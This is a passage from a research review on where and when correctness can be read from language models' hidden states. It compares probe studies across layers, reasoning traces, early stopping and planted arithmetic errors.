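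Qwen3 models are hybrids that can write a long chain of thought before answering or answer at once. Mrykhin and Malykh do not state which mode they used. Their prompts asked for brief answers on TriviaQA, step-by-step solutions on GSM8K and a single letter without explanation on MedQA. These prompts suggest that the responses were short, but the models may still have written a chain of thought first. The results are therefore weaker evidence about instruction-tuned models than results from a model without a reasoning mode.

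The reported best layer is the median over the three datasets for each model, and over the three models for each dataset.

| Median over | Relative depth | Layers before the last |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (28 layers) | 68% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 69% | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B (64 layers) | 89% | 7 |
| TriviaQA | 68% | 15 |
| GSM8K | 69% | 9 |
| MedQA | 89% | 3 |

Mrykhin and Malykh argue that the distance from the last layer is a steadier guide than relative depth. If the peak lies *k* layers before the end of a network with *L* layers, its relative depth is

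1 − *k* / *L*

With *k* = 10, this gives 64% for 28 layers, 72% for 36 and 84% for 64. These values roughly match the medians for the three models, so the rule accounts for the later relative peak in Qwen3-32B.

But the rule doesn't carry over to different datasets or model families. The median distance ranges from 3 layers on MedQA to 15 on TriviaQA. In the eight instruction-tuned models that Cho and colleagues studied, the best layer is 7 to 15 layers before the end. Even models from the same developer differ this much, with a distance of 7 in Qwen2-7B and 15 in Qwen2.5-14B.

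Each median also comes from only three values. On MedQA, the linear probe for Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of only 0.51, which is near chance, so its best layer is not meaningful. The MedQA median therefore effectively depends on the two larger models.

| AUROC of the linear probe | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

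Larger models do not give consistently better scores here, unlike in Wu and Wei's experiments. The labels probably explain much of the difference. Wu and Wei used the same true and false statements for every model, whereas here the labels depend on each model's own answers. A larger model gets the easy questions right, and its remaining errors may be harder to detect. There may also be few of them, which makes the AUROC less precise.

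These scores are well above chance, except for the smallest model on MedQA, but far below the 0.91 to 0.97 for supplied TruthfulQA answers. The datasets also differ, so the kind of answer may not explain the whole gap. But a model's own wrong answer is one to which it assigned a high probability, so it should be harder to recognise as wrong than an answer chosen by someone else.

Mrykhin and Malykh mainly propose inserting a few trainable vectors into the model's input and training them together with the linear probe while the model stays frozen. This clearly improved the AUROC in eight of the nine combinations, by up to 0.11. Because the inserted vectors change every hidden state after them, the higher scores show that a suitable input can make correctness easier to read, but not that the original hidden states already contained it in linear form.

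The probes also worked on answers written by other models. On TriviaQA, probes on the hidden states of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, were usually the best at detecting correctness, even when a smaller model had written the answers. This suggests that at least part of the signal comes from information in the reading model about the question and answer. If the probes mainly detected the writing model's uncertainty as it generated an answer, that model's own hidden states should have worked best.

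### What can be read before the model answers?

At the end of the prompt, a probe can at best predict how likely the model is to answer the question correctly.

Mrykhin and Malykh repeated their experiment with probes that read only the prompt. The median best layer was the same as after the answer for the two smaller Qwen3 models (layers 19 and 25) and slightly earlier for Qwen3-32B (layer 53 instead of 57). With the trainable input vectors, these probes beat ordinary linear probes that read the finished answer in eight of nine combinations. Much of what a linear probe detects after an answer may therefore be the difficulty of the question. But the two kinds of probe differ in method as well as in the token they read, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse an ordinary linear probe performs without the answer.

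The depth of the peaks before the answer also varies by dataset, with a median of 58% on TriviaQA, 69% on GSM8K and 83% on MedQA. MedQA depends heavily on medical knowledge but peaks later than the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, so the order does not follow a simple division into knowledge and reasoning.

Three purely instruction-tuned models show a sharper contrast between tasks, but the probes predicted a different label. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions. At each layer, a linear probe read the last prompt token and predicted which option was right, regardless of what the model would answer. Two datasets mainly require knowledge (BioMixQA, on biomedicine, and SciQ, on school science), and two require reasoning (LogiQA, on logic, and MathQA).

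On the knowledge datasets, probe accuracy rose through the middle and late layers in all three models. On the reasoning datasets, the probes for Llama and OLMo stayed close to the baseline of always choosing the most frequent option. Their best accuracies were 29% to 34%, compared with baselines of 28% on LogiQA and 24% on MathQA. Only Qwen's probes rose clearly above the baselines, starting at about layer 20 of 28 (71% of depth).

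| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Kind of task | Best accuracy above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 points |
| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 points |
| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 points |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 points |

In Qwen, most of the contrast comes from SciQ. BioMixQA is only four points ahead of LogiQA, so these four datasets do not establish a general divide between knowledge and reasoning.

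Wang and colleagues first used a different prompt template for each kind of task, which alone could have produced the contrast, so they also ran every dataset with both templates. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was still higher on the knowledge datasets, so the difference in templates does not fully explain the result.

An instruction-tuned model usually has to write out several steps to solve a MathQA problem. At the end of the prompt it hasn't written any of them, so its hidden states may not encode the right option at any layer. A low probe score there reflects what the model can compute without writing, and doesn't show that correctness is harder to read in reasoning tasks in general. On SciQ, if the model answers most questions correctly, the probe may only be detecting the letter that comes next. The rise in the middle and late layers would then show at which layers the model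 picks its answer.

The weak scores on reasoning tasks fit the later onset that Ghosh and colleagues found for mathematics at the same token, but neither study predicted whether the model's own answer would be correct.

### The task gap narrows when the answer is in the text

The base Llama-3.1-8B shows no comparable gap when it reads supplied answers. Besides the six benchmarks above, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* covers four factual datasets. Three are from FACTOR, in which each wrong option changes a single fact in a correct passage, and the fourth is VitaminC, in which the model compares a claim with evidence. Linear probes trained on each dataset did best at layers 12 to 16, compared with 13 to 16 for the other benchmarks. The probes on the factual datasets covered only every fourth layer from 8 to 28, so they could have missed a difference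 of two or three layers, but not a large one.

When the answer is already in the text, the model only has to recognise it, even if finding it would have taken several steps. This could explain why the gap is small. The benchmarks are also easier than MathQA. Most test school science and common sense, and a model can answer many of their questions from memory.

The dataset affects the AUROC much more than it affects the layer where the AUROC peaks. At layer 14 of the same model, a linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.92 on FACTOR's expert questions and only 0.61 on its Wikipedia passages, even though both used the same kind of label. A single AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how well correctness can be read from that layer in general.

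Probes trained on one dataset often fail on another. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of their three datasets and tested them on the third, the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. All the peaks in this section come from probes trained and tested on the same kind of question.

Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the differences between datasets. They placed either the right or a wrong option after each question, compared the two hidden states and subtracted the similarity of randomly paired completions:

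adjusted similarity = cos(*h*⁺, *h*⁻) − average cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)

Here *h*⁺ is the state for the right option and *h*⁻ is the state for the wrong one. The two states were generally further apart on the knowledge datasets than on the reasoning datasets. Wang and colleagues note that the wrong options may explain this difference. A wrong answer in biology often names something entirely different, while a wrong answer in mathematics may look almost the same as the right one.

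### What happens in the last layers

Even when correctness is most readable before the last layer, the information can remain in later layers. The clearest test again uses the base Llama-3.1-8B and supplied answers. The full detector in *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* combines changes between layers with hidden states from a chosen set of layers. The paper varies that set and reports how often the detector gives the right candidate the highest score, averaged over eight benchmarks.

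| Layers that supply the hidden states | Right candidate scored highest |
|---|---|
| Early | 63.7% |
| Middle third | 75.6% |
| Late | 69.5% |
| All 32 | 74.0% |

The late layers scored six points lower than the middle layers and six points higher than the early ones. In every condition, the detector also received the changes between all layers, which may have made these gaps smaller than they would be with hidden states alone. Using all layers worked best on the factual datasets, so the late layers evidently help there.

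The usual explanation for the decline is that the last layers prepare the next-token prediction. Information about whether the previous answer was right may not help with that, so later layers may overwrite it or rotate it into a form that is harder to detect with a linear probe. If so, peaks could still occur in late layers when the next token depends on whether the answer is correct, for example when the prompt asks if it is true. None of these experiments tested this by varying the next token.

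### Which internal signals carry most of the information?

Correctness takes up only a few directions in the hidden state, at least for supplied answers. Cho and colleagues used partial least squares to reduce each hidden state to the few directions that vary most strongly with the label, then trained a probe on them. For all 11 models, the probes did best with two to eight directions and got worse with more. In GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32, because the additional directions mostly added noise.

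Within such a small space, a probe hardly needs training. Cho and colleagues computed the average position of the right answers, μ₊, and of the wrong answers, μ₋, and scored a new answer *x* by its distance from each:

score = exp(−‖*x* − μ₊‖) / (exp(−‖*x* − μ₊‖) + exp(−‖*x* − μ₋‖))

If *x* is at distance 1 from the right answers and 2 from the wrong ones, its score is about 0.73. This rule came within 0.02 AUROC of the trained linear probe. Right and wrong answers therefore differ mainly in their averages, a kind of difference that a linear probe can detect. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that it remains open whether the same holds for answers that a model writes itself.

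Researchers can also train a classifier on only the differences between neighbouring layers, which leave out whatever the layers share, such as the identity of the token. On ARC-Challenge, a linear probe on a single hidden state of the base Llama-3.1-8B picked the right candidate in 69% of the questions, while a neural network that read the differences across all layers and tokens did so in 62%. On benchmarks that the classifiers had not seen in training, however, the average over the six training sets was 57% for the hidden-state probe, 63% for the differences and 72% for the full detector. A hidden state therefore holds more information about correctness than the differences do, but a probe trained on it also learns features specific to the training data.

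Attention patterns also differ between right and wrong answers. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of attention, which is low when a token attends to a few earlier tokens and high when it attends to many. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated answers, this entropy fluctuated more in wrong ones than in right ones. The difference was statistically significant at layers 3 and 22 of 28 on SciQ, MathQA and LogiQA, and at layer 14 on the last two. On SciQ, average entropy was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Because the effect appears even at layer 3, it may reflect the wording of wrong answers, such as hesitation or repetition, as much as any representation of their correctness.

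Internal signals are most useful when the model's output is misleading. Cho and colleagues compared probes with P(True), the probability that a model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.64 and the probe 0.94. The two methods performed about equally on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and the factual claims in FEVER, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for P(True) and 0.91 to 0.97 for the probe. TruthfulQA is built around misconceptions that models tend to repeat with confidence, so the model assigns a high probability to the wrong answer even where a probe can still identify it as wrong.

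The base Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar split. Choosing the candidate the model gave the highest probability yielded the right answer to 55% of the questions on the eight reasoning benchmarks, compared with 73% for the full detector. On the three FACTOR datasets, the model's probabilities did 5 to 14 points better than the detector, which was trained only on reasoning questions. A passage with one altered fact is usually less probable, so the model's output already contains most of the relevant information.

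### The range of peak depths

The table lists the results with an available peak layer. For results that cover several datasets, the last column gives the range across them.

| Model | Target | Token | Peak depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, three sizes, base (Cho and colleagues) | Is the supplied answer right? | Last of the answer | 100% | 0.80–0.84 |
| Eight models, 1–14B, instruction-tuned (Cho and colleagues) | Is the supplied answer right? | Last of the answer | 46–75% | 0.91–0.97 |
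| Llama-3.1-8B, base (*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*) | Which supplied answer is right? | Last of the answer | 41–50% | Accuracy only: 65–86% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, hybrid, mode not stated (Mrykhin and Malykh) | Is the model's own answer right? | Second-last of the answer | 68% | 0.51–0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid, mode not stated (Mrykhin and Malykh) | Is the model's own answer right? | Second-last of the answer | 69% | 0.70–0.78 |
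| Qwen3-32B, hybrid, mode not stated (Mrykhin and Malykh) | Is the model's own answer right? | Second-last of the answer | 89% | 0.70–0.76 |

When instruction-tuned models read supplied answers, the evidence suggests that correctness is most readable between roughly 45% and 75% of depth. For a model's own answers, the medians of 68% to 89% suggest a later peak, consistent with the 70% to 85% band in *Hidden Error Awareness*. But the later medians come from hybrids on different datasets, so they cannot show that judging one's own answer requires deeper layers. A search of a new instruction-tuned model should cover at least 40% to 90% of depth, plus the last layer if the model is small.

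## Where and when is correctness readable in reasoning models?

A reasoning model may state several answers before it settles on one, so correctness can change within a response. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 gets 398, writes "wait", gets 408, and then confirms 408 with a second calculation. A probe that tracks whether the latest answer is correct should give a low score after 398 and a high score both times the model reaches 408. Researchers therefore have to ask when the signal appears as well as at which layer.

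Traces differ in length, so researchers often give a position as a fraction of the full trace. The halfway point may be token 300 in one trace and token 6,000 in another, and nobody can locate it until the trace has ended.

### Correctness at intermediate answers

Zhang and colleagues examined many points in each reasoning trace, but only at the last layer. They split each trace into chunks at phrases that usually open a new line of reasoning, such as "wait", "alternatively", "double-check" and "another way". Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the answers and recorded no answer for chunks that contained only reflection.

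They used six reasoning models. Five were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the sixth, QwQ-32B, with reinforcement learning. Three of the four datasets (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) contain math problems, and the fourth, KnowLogic, contains logic problems built from common-sense facts. The table gives the figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The first three columns describe the training data, and the last two give the probe's results on test problems from the same dataset.

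| Dataset | Chunks per problem | Tokens per chunk | Answers that are right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.4 | 328 | 71% | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| MATH | 6.3 | 615 | 77% | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| AIME | 7.8 | 1,652 | 35% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| KnowLogic | 7.7 | 1,080 | 44% | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The model produced about as many intermediate answers on grade-school word problems as on competition problems, so many of these answers must be repeated checks. On the mathematics datasets, the probe's AUROC is well above 0.7 and its probabilities are close to the observed frequencies, though they are least close on AIME. The probe ranks answers much less reliably on logic problems.

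In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the best probe had no hidden layer, so correctness at the end of a chunk is often linearly readable.

Unequal numbers of right and wrong answers distort some of the reported accuracies. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the probe was 83% accurate, but it labelled 99% of the right answers as right and hardly ever recognised a wrong one. Its macro F1 was 0.49. F1 combines precision (the share of answers given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of answers deserving a label that receive it), and macro F1 averages the F1 for right and wrong answers. On AIME, the probe for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was 85% accurate, but its precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the test answers were right, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have reached about 88%. The AIME test also had only 30 problems for this model, and the 323 chunks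 cut from them are far from independent.

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Their appendix lists the same within-dataset scores for five different models, apparently copied from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The gains and losses printed beside the transfer scores are therefore unreliable, but the transfer scores can still be compared.

| AUROC | Trained on MATH, tested on KnowLogic | Trained on KnowLogic, tested on MATH |
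|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.76 | 0.81 |

In all five models, probes trained on logic ranked mathematical answers better than probes trained on mathematics ranked logical ones. Answers to the logic problems may be hard to judge whatever the training data, which fits the AUROC of 0.67 in the previous table. This explanation is likelier than the two domains simply using different directions in the hidden state, because transfer should then fail both ways.

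Differences between datasets in the share of right answers may explain why calibration transfers less well than ranking. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on KnowLogic had an ECE of 0.36 on GSM8K. Only 21% of the model's answers in the KnowLogic training data were right, compared with 64% in GSM8K, so a probe that had learned the KnowLogic rate would have greatly underestimated the chance that a GSM8K answer was right.

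Zhang and colleagues also found correctness less readable in an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a comparison the next section examines. They discarded traces longer than 30,000 tokens, which may have removed some of the hardest problems. This is one of several ways trace length can affect a probe's score.

### Before the answer is written

The signal begins before the model states its answer. Zhang and colleagues took hidden states from paragraphs inside each chunk of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's MATH traces and predicted whether the coming intermediate answer would be right. Accuracy and AUROC rose as the paragraphs approached the answer. The ECE reached its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way through a chunk, but the Brier score continued to improve until the final positions. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities:

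Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

where *yᵢ* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It rewards a probe both for honest probabilities and for separating right answers from wrong ones. Since calibration had stopped improving, the later gains must come mostly from better separation.

This build-up could arise because, halfway through a chunk, the model may already have written the mistake that will make its answer wrong, and the probe then detects that mistake. The probe could also pick up on answers from earlier chunks. In the trace above, the model reaches 408 before the third chunk, which ends by confirming it. A probe at the start of that chunk could predict whether the "future" answer is correct by detecting whether the previous one was. This probably happens often, since each problem has six to eight chunks and many of them are checks. Testing only the first chunk of each trace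 would remove the influence of earlier answers.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. The probe used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens. The test excluded responses that had stated an answer by then, which left 412 responses to 165 questions. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for a probe on surface features of the text. Only 45 of the responses were wrong, so the size of the gain is uncertain, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.37.

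A second language model, fine-tuned to read the visible text, predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. So although a probe can use the early signal, much of that signal may also be available to anyone who can judge from the question and the opening words how likely the model is to fail.

### Which layers predict the coming answer?

*Reasoning Theater* provides the most detailed profile across all layers and moments, but its probes predict which option the model will finally choose, whether or not it is correct. The two main models are the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI. Both answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains multi-step, graduate-level science questions.

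The researchers trained one attention probe per layer on MMLU-Redux. During training they cut each response at a random point so the probe learned to work with any amount of text. At test time the probe read everything up to a given token and assigned a probability to each answer option. The score averages accuracy over all positions in a response and then over all questions, so a high score requires the probe to be accurate early in the response.

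| Probe on DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 32 | 88.0% |
| Linear probe on single tokens | 32 | 31.9% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 25 | 28.2% |

Some single tokens may carry the answer even though the linear probe nearly failed, because one set of weights had to work at every position, including commas and connecting words. If one token in ten revealed the answer perfectly and the rest revealed nothing, a linear probe would average 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 25% = 32.5%, about the observed score, while an attention probe could find the informative tokens and keep using them. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but averaging over arbitrary tokens can nearly hide a strong signal in the same way.

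In DeepSeek-R1, which has 61 layers, attention probes predicted the answer from about layer 20 to layer 60, with a sharp change at around layer 20. The onset is therefore near 33% of depth, although the paper's main text mentions only the second half of the layers. In GPT-OSS, which has 36 layers, probes predicted the answer in roughly the last two thirds to three quarters of the layers and also had some success in the first few.

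The profile across layers is more of a plateau than a peak. The probes transferred to GPQA-Diamond without further training and reached 68% for DeepSeek-R1, with layer 39 listed as the best. Other analyses of the same benchmark use layer 52. For most purposes, the exact choice of layer between 39 and 52 seems to matter little.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also places the best layers for predicting a final answer between the middle and the end of the model. Its analysis uses layer 48 of 64 in a Qwen3 model and layer 21 of 28 in a second model, both exactly 75% of depth. The researchers measured only selected layers, so this agreement may partly result from how they spaced them. Within individual traces, accuracy often jumped at one point instead of climbing steadily.

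When the answer becomes readable depends strongly on the task. On the recall questions of MMLU-Redux, probes for DeepSeek-R1 did much better than chance while the model was still processing the question. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, they started near chance and improved as the trace went on. The researchers also gave each partial trace to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it which option the model was leaning towards. Gemini lagged far behind the probes on MMLU-Redux, while the two improved together on GPQA-Diamond. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the slopes of the two accuracy curves was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

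They call the large gap "performative" reasoning because the model continues to write as if it were undecided. But they instructed Gemini not to solve the question and to withhold a guess if the text showed no commitment to an answer, so its guesses measure what the trace openly reveals. A reader allowed to solve the question could do better, and on recall questions could often name the model's answer from the question alone.

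DeepSeek-R1 changed course, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", less often when the probe was confident throughout. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe stayed at 90% confidence or more from start to finish. These traces had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Within a trace, the connection between changes of course and shifts in the probe's prediction was much weaker. A search for changes of course within ten steps of a 20-point shift in the probe's top probability gave results that differed by model and dataset, and also changed with the window size. A trace with many reversals is therefore more likely to be an uncertain one, but a single "wait" does not reliably show where the internal prediction moved.

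### Why the distilled models' profiles have gaps

The same method gave much less orderly profiles for the distilled Qwen models on MMLU-Redux.

| Distilled model | Accuracy at the best layer | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.4% | Second half of the layers, rising gradually during the trace |
| 7B | 64.5% | Similar, but readable earlier in the trace at the successful layers |
| 14B | 71.8% | Most layers fail |
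| 32B | 73.4% | Success varies erratically between layers |

*Reasoning Theater* suggests that unstable probe training explains why, in the 14-billion-parameter profile, the coming answer appears readable at a few scattered layers but not at those in between. A real gap would be odd because a signal in the residual stream normally persists until a later layer removes it.

The search for training settings supports that explanation. On DeepSeek-R1, the best layer's accuracy fell from 88% to about 79% when the researchers lowered the learning rate tenfold, and to 25.5%, which is chance, when they lowered it a hundredfold, although the hidden states were the same each time. Because the learning rate alone can make probes fail at every layer of DeepSeek-R1, a failed probe at layer 20 of the 14-billion-parameter model is weak evidence that the layer lacks the signal. Repeating the training with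 several random starting points would show which gaps are real.

The gain from size is easier to interpret at the start of the trace, where larger models' answers were more predictable, presumably because these models can recall more of the facts. The smallest model needed much of its trace to reach an answer, and its probe accuracy rose sharply only in the second half.

### Stopping early

If a probe can recognise a correct answer, the model could stop there and save the remaining tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MATH with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They applied the probe to the intermediate answers in each finished trace, in order, and kept the first whose estimated probability of being correct exceeded a threshold.

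| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 88.6% | – |
| Stop above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

On a test set of about 500 problems, the 0.4-point loss amounts to two problems. For a similar number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a threshold of 0.80. The probe's advantage therefore comes from choosing when to stop for each problem.

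The attention probes in *Reasoning Theater* can stop generation even before the model has written an answer, because the option they rate most probable is used as the answer. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% of the tokens, and accuracy rose by at most about one question. For GPT-OSS, early stopping saved 61% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 95% of the accuracy, and it saved 26% on GPQA-Diamond and kept 98%.

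Here accuracy means agreement with the right answer, so confidence about which option the model will choose also carries information about correctness, almost inevitably so on questions the model mostly gets right. The savings are larger on MMLU-Redux because the model settles the recall questions earlier.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that an outside rule can use the model's correctness signal to save tokens. They also take the wasted tokens as a sign that the model encodes correctness but fails to use it, which the experiment doesn't establish. DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded right answers and proper format without penalizing length, and the distilled models learned to imitate its traces. For a model trained that way, another check carries no penalty and occasionally catches a mistake. *Reasoning Theater* similarly argues that continuing can be rational even at high confidence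 if only expected accuracy counts. A model could therefore use information about correctness, for example to determine whether to revise an answer, and still write more than necessary.

### Errors planted in the trace

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B and three distilled models, R1-8B (based on Llama), R1-14B and R1-32B (both based on Qwen). They used a linear probe to distinguish two groups of responses, which were not defined by whether the answer was correct. The probe separated the groups almost perfectly at most depths, and on GSM8K almost from the first layers.

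To build them, the researchers asked GPT-5 to write the opening of a reasoning trace with an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6. They placed this opening at the start of the model's trace and let the model continue. Often the mistake spread through the trace and led to a wrong conclusion, but the model still gave the right final answer. On GSM8K, this happened in 55% to 77% of runs for the three R1 models and in 20% for Qwen3-4B. Without a planted error, it happened in at most 2% of runs.

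For 1,000 GSM8K training questions, the researchers then paired an ordinary run, whose trace and final answer were both correct, with a run whose final answer was correct despite the planted error corrupting the trace. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the final answer and trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish the two kinds of run.

| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, MATH500 |
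|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21 of 36 | 58% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| R1-8B | 31 of 32 | 97% | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| R1-14B | 28 of 48 | 58% | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| R1-32B | 38 of 64 | 59% | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Most layers score near 1.0, so the position of the best one means little. Calibration changed more with depth, from poor in the lower layers to markedly better in the middle.

Every final answer in both groups is correct, so these scores cannot measure final-answer correctness. Phan and colleagues interpret the difference between the groups as a hidden critique, an internal process that detects and corrects the error. If they are right, the difference should depend on the model comparing the trace with the problem, and it seems very unlikely that the model could finish this comparison in the first few layers.

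A simpler explanation for those layers is that the text differs. Phan and colleagues observe that in ordinary runs the final answer only summarises the trace. After a corrupted trace, the model has to redo the calculation, so the answer may be worded differently. At layer 0, averaging over the answer's tokens just averages their word embeddings, which is much like counting which words occur. Within a few more layers, attention can also bring in features of the corrupted trace, including GPT-5's style. Pairing runs on the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation, but not these differences. A classifier trained only on the words of the final answers would show how much of the AUROC the wording explains.

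Phan and colleagues address part of this concern by applying the original probe to "unrecovered" runs, which had a planted error and a wrong final answer.

| Share classified as recovered | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 99.5% |
| R1-8B | 67% | 99.8% |
| R1-14B | 68% | 98.7% |
| R1-32B | 68% | 99.8% |

They compare the middle column with 50%, the rate of a random classifier, and conclude that the probe detects recovery and not corruption. But 50% is the wrong reference point, because the probe was trained to distinguish ordinary runs from recovered ones. If it detected only recovery, it should classify almost no unrecovered runs as recovered, so the rate should be near 0%. If it detected only corruption, the rate should be near 100%. Rates of 64% to 68% suggest that it responds to both, with corruption contributing a good deal.

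A second probe comes much closer to measuring correctness. It learned to distinguish right final answers from wrong ones using only examples with corrupted traces.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21 of 36 | 58% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| R1-8B | 13 of 32 | 41% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| R1-14B | 28 of 48 | 58% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| R1-32B | 44 of 64 | 69% | 0.91 | 0.88 |

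The AUROC falls but remains high when both groups contain a planted error. The researchers chose these layers for their effect in steering experiments, so picking the best probe score cannot have inflated the results. But they tested only one layer per model, so the results don't show how readability varies across layers, and correctness may be just as readable at layer 5 or at the last layer.

After a corrupted trace, a right final answer must contradict the trace's conclusion, while a wrong one often repeats it. A probe trained on this label might therefore detect whether the answer agrees with the trace rather than whether it is correct. Testing the probe on ordinary runs would expose this, because right answers there usually agree with the trace and the probe would label most of them wrong.

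Jia and Mu used probes to predict whether a distilled model would follow an altered step to a wrong answer, and the probes did best at 71% of the model's depth. Every response in this test contained an altered step, so the late peak fits the idea that early layers mainly detect that a trace is corrupted, while the outcome becomes easier to read in later layers.

### Comparing the profiles

The results appear to disagree about where the signal lies, but they come from different measurements.

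| | Zhang and colleagues | *Reasoning Theater* | Phan and colleagues, first probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Is the intermediate answer right? | Which option will the model choose? | Did the trace contain a planted error? (all final answers right) |
| Tokens | Last token of each chunk | All tokens up to a given point | Average over the final answer |
| Layers | Last only | All | All |
| Probe | Linear or small MLP | Attention | Linear |
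| Readable | At the last layer | From about a third of depth in DeepSeek-R1 | At most depths, on GSM8K from the start |

The choice of token can explain why single-token probes worked for Zhang and colleagues and nearly failed on DeepSeek-R1. At the end of a chunk, the model has just stated an answer, which usually isn't true in the middle of a sentence. The labels could also explain the difference, because judging an answer already written is a different task from predicting one of four letters. Training a linear probe on DeepSeek-R1 using only the ends of chunks would separate the two explanations.

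The type of probe also affects the onset. An attention probe at layer 20 succeeds if any earlier token, including one in the question, holds the answer in readable form at that layer. A single-token probe succeeds only if the information has reached the token it reads, which may require attention in a later layer to copy it there. The onset a third of the way through DeepSeek-R1's layers could therefore come well before the layer where the latest token itself carries the answer. Averaging over the final answer, as Phan and colleagues did, also combines information from many tokens, but it weights them equally and so retains general features of the wording.

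This leaves only two firm measurements of the depth at which a reasoning model encodes the correctness of its own answers. One is at the last layer at the end of a chunk, and the other is at single layers between 41% and 69% of depth in final answers that follow a planted error. The broad plateau in DeepSeek-R1 concerns the model's choice rather than its correctness, and the early signal in Phan and colleagues' first probe probably comes largely from the text. To measure correctness across layers, a researcher could use Zhang and colleagues' labels and train the same linear probe at every layer, keeping all chunks from one problem in the same data split.

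## What do direct comparisons of the two kinds of model show?

Several studies apply the same method to both reasoning and instruction-tuned models. They mostly find that information related to correctness is easier to read from the reasoning model, but they provide much less evidence about which layers encode it. Comparing the layer profiles in the last two sections can't show what reasoning training changes, because those profiles come from different models, questions and probes.

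### Two Llama models at the last layer

Zhang and colleagues compared a matched pair of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on MATH. They probed last-layer hidden states to predict whether each model's own answer was right. For the distilled model, they used one hidden state per intermediate answer. The instruction-tuned model writes a short solution and stops, so they treated its whole response as a single chunk and probed the last token. To make the two targets more similar, they also tested the distilled model's probe on final answers alone.

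The probe did much worse on the instruction-tuned model, with lower classification scores and higher calibration errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens the model's ability to verify its own work, but say the origin of this ability remains unclear. *Hidden Error Awareness* reports a similar gap, with probe scores of 0.852 for its distilled 7-billion-parameter model and 0.669 for the other model of that size.

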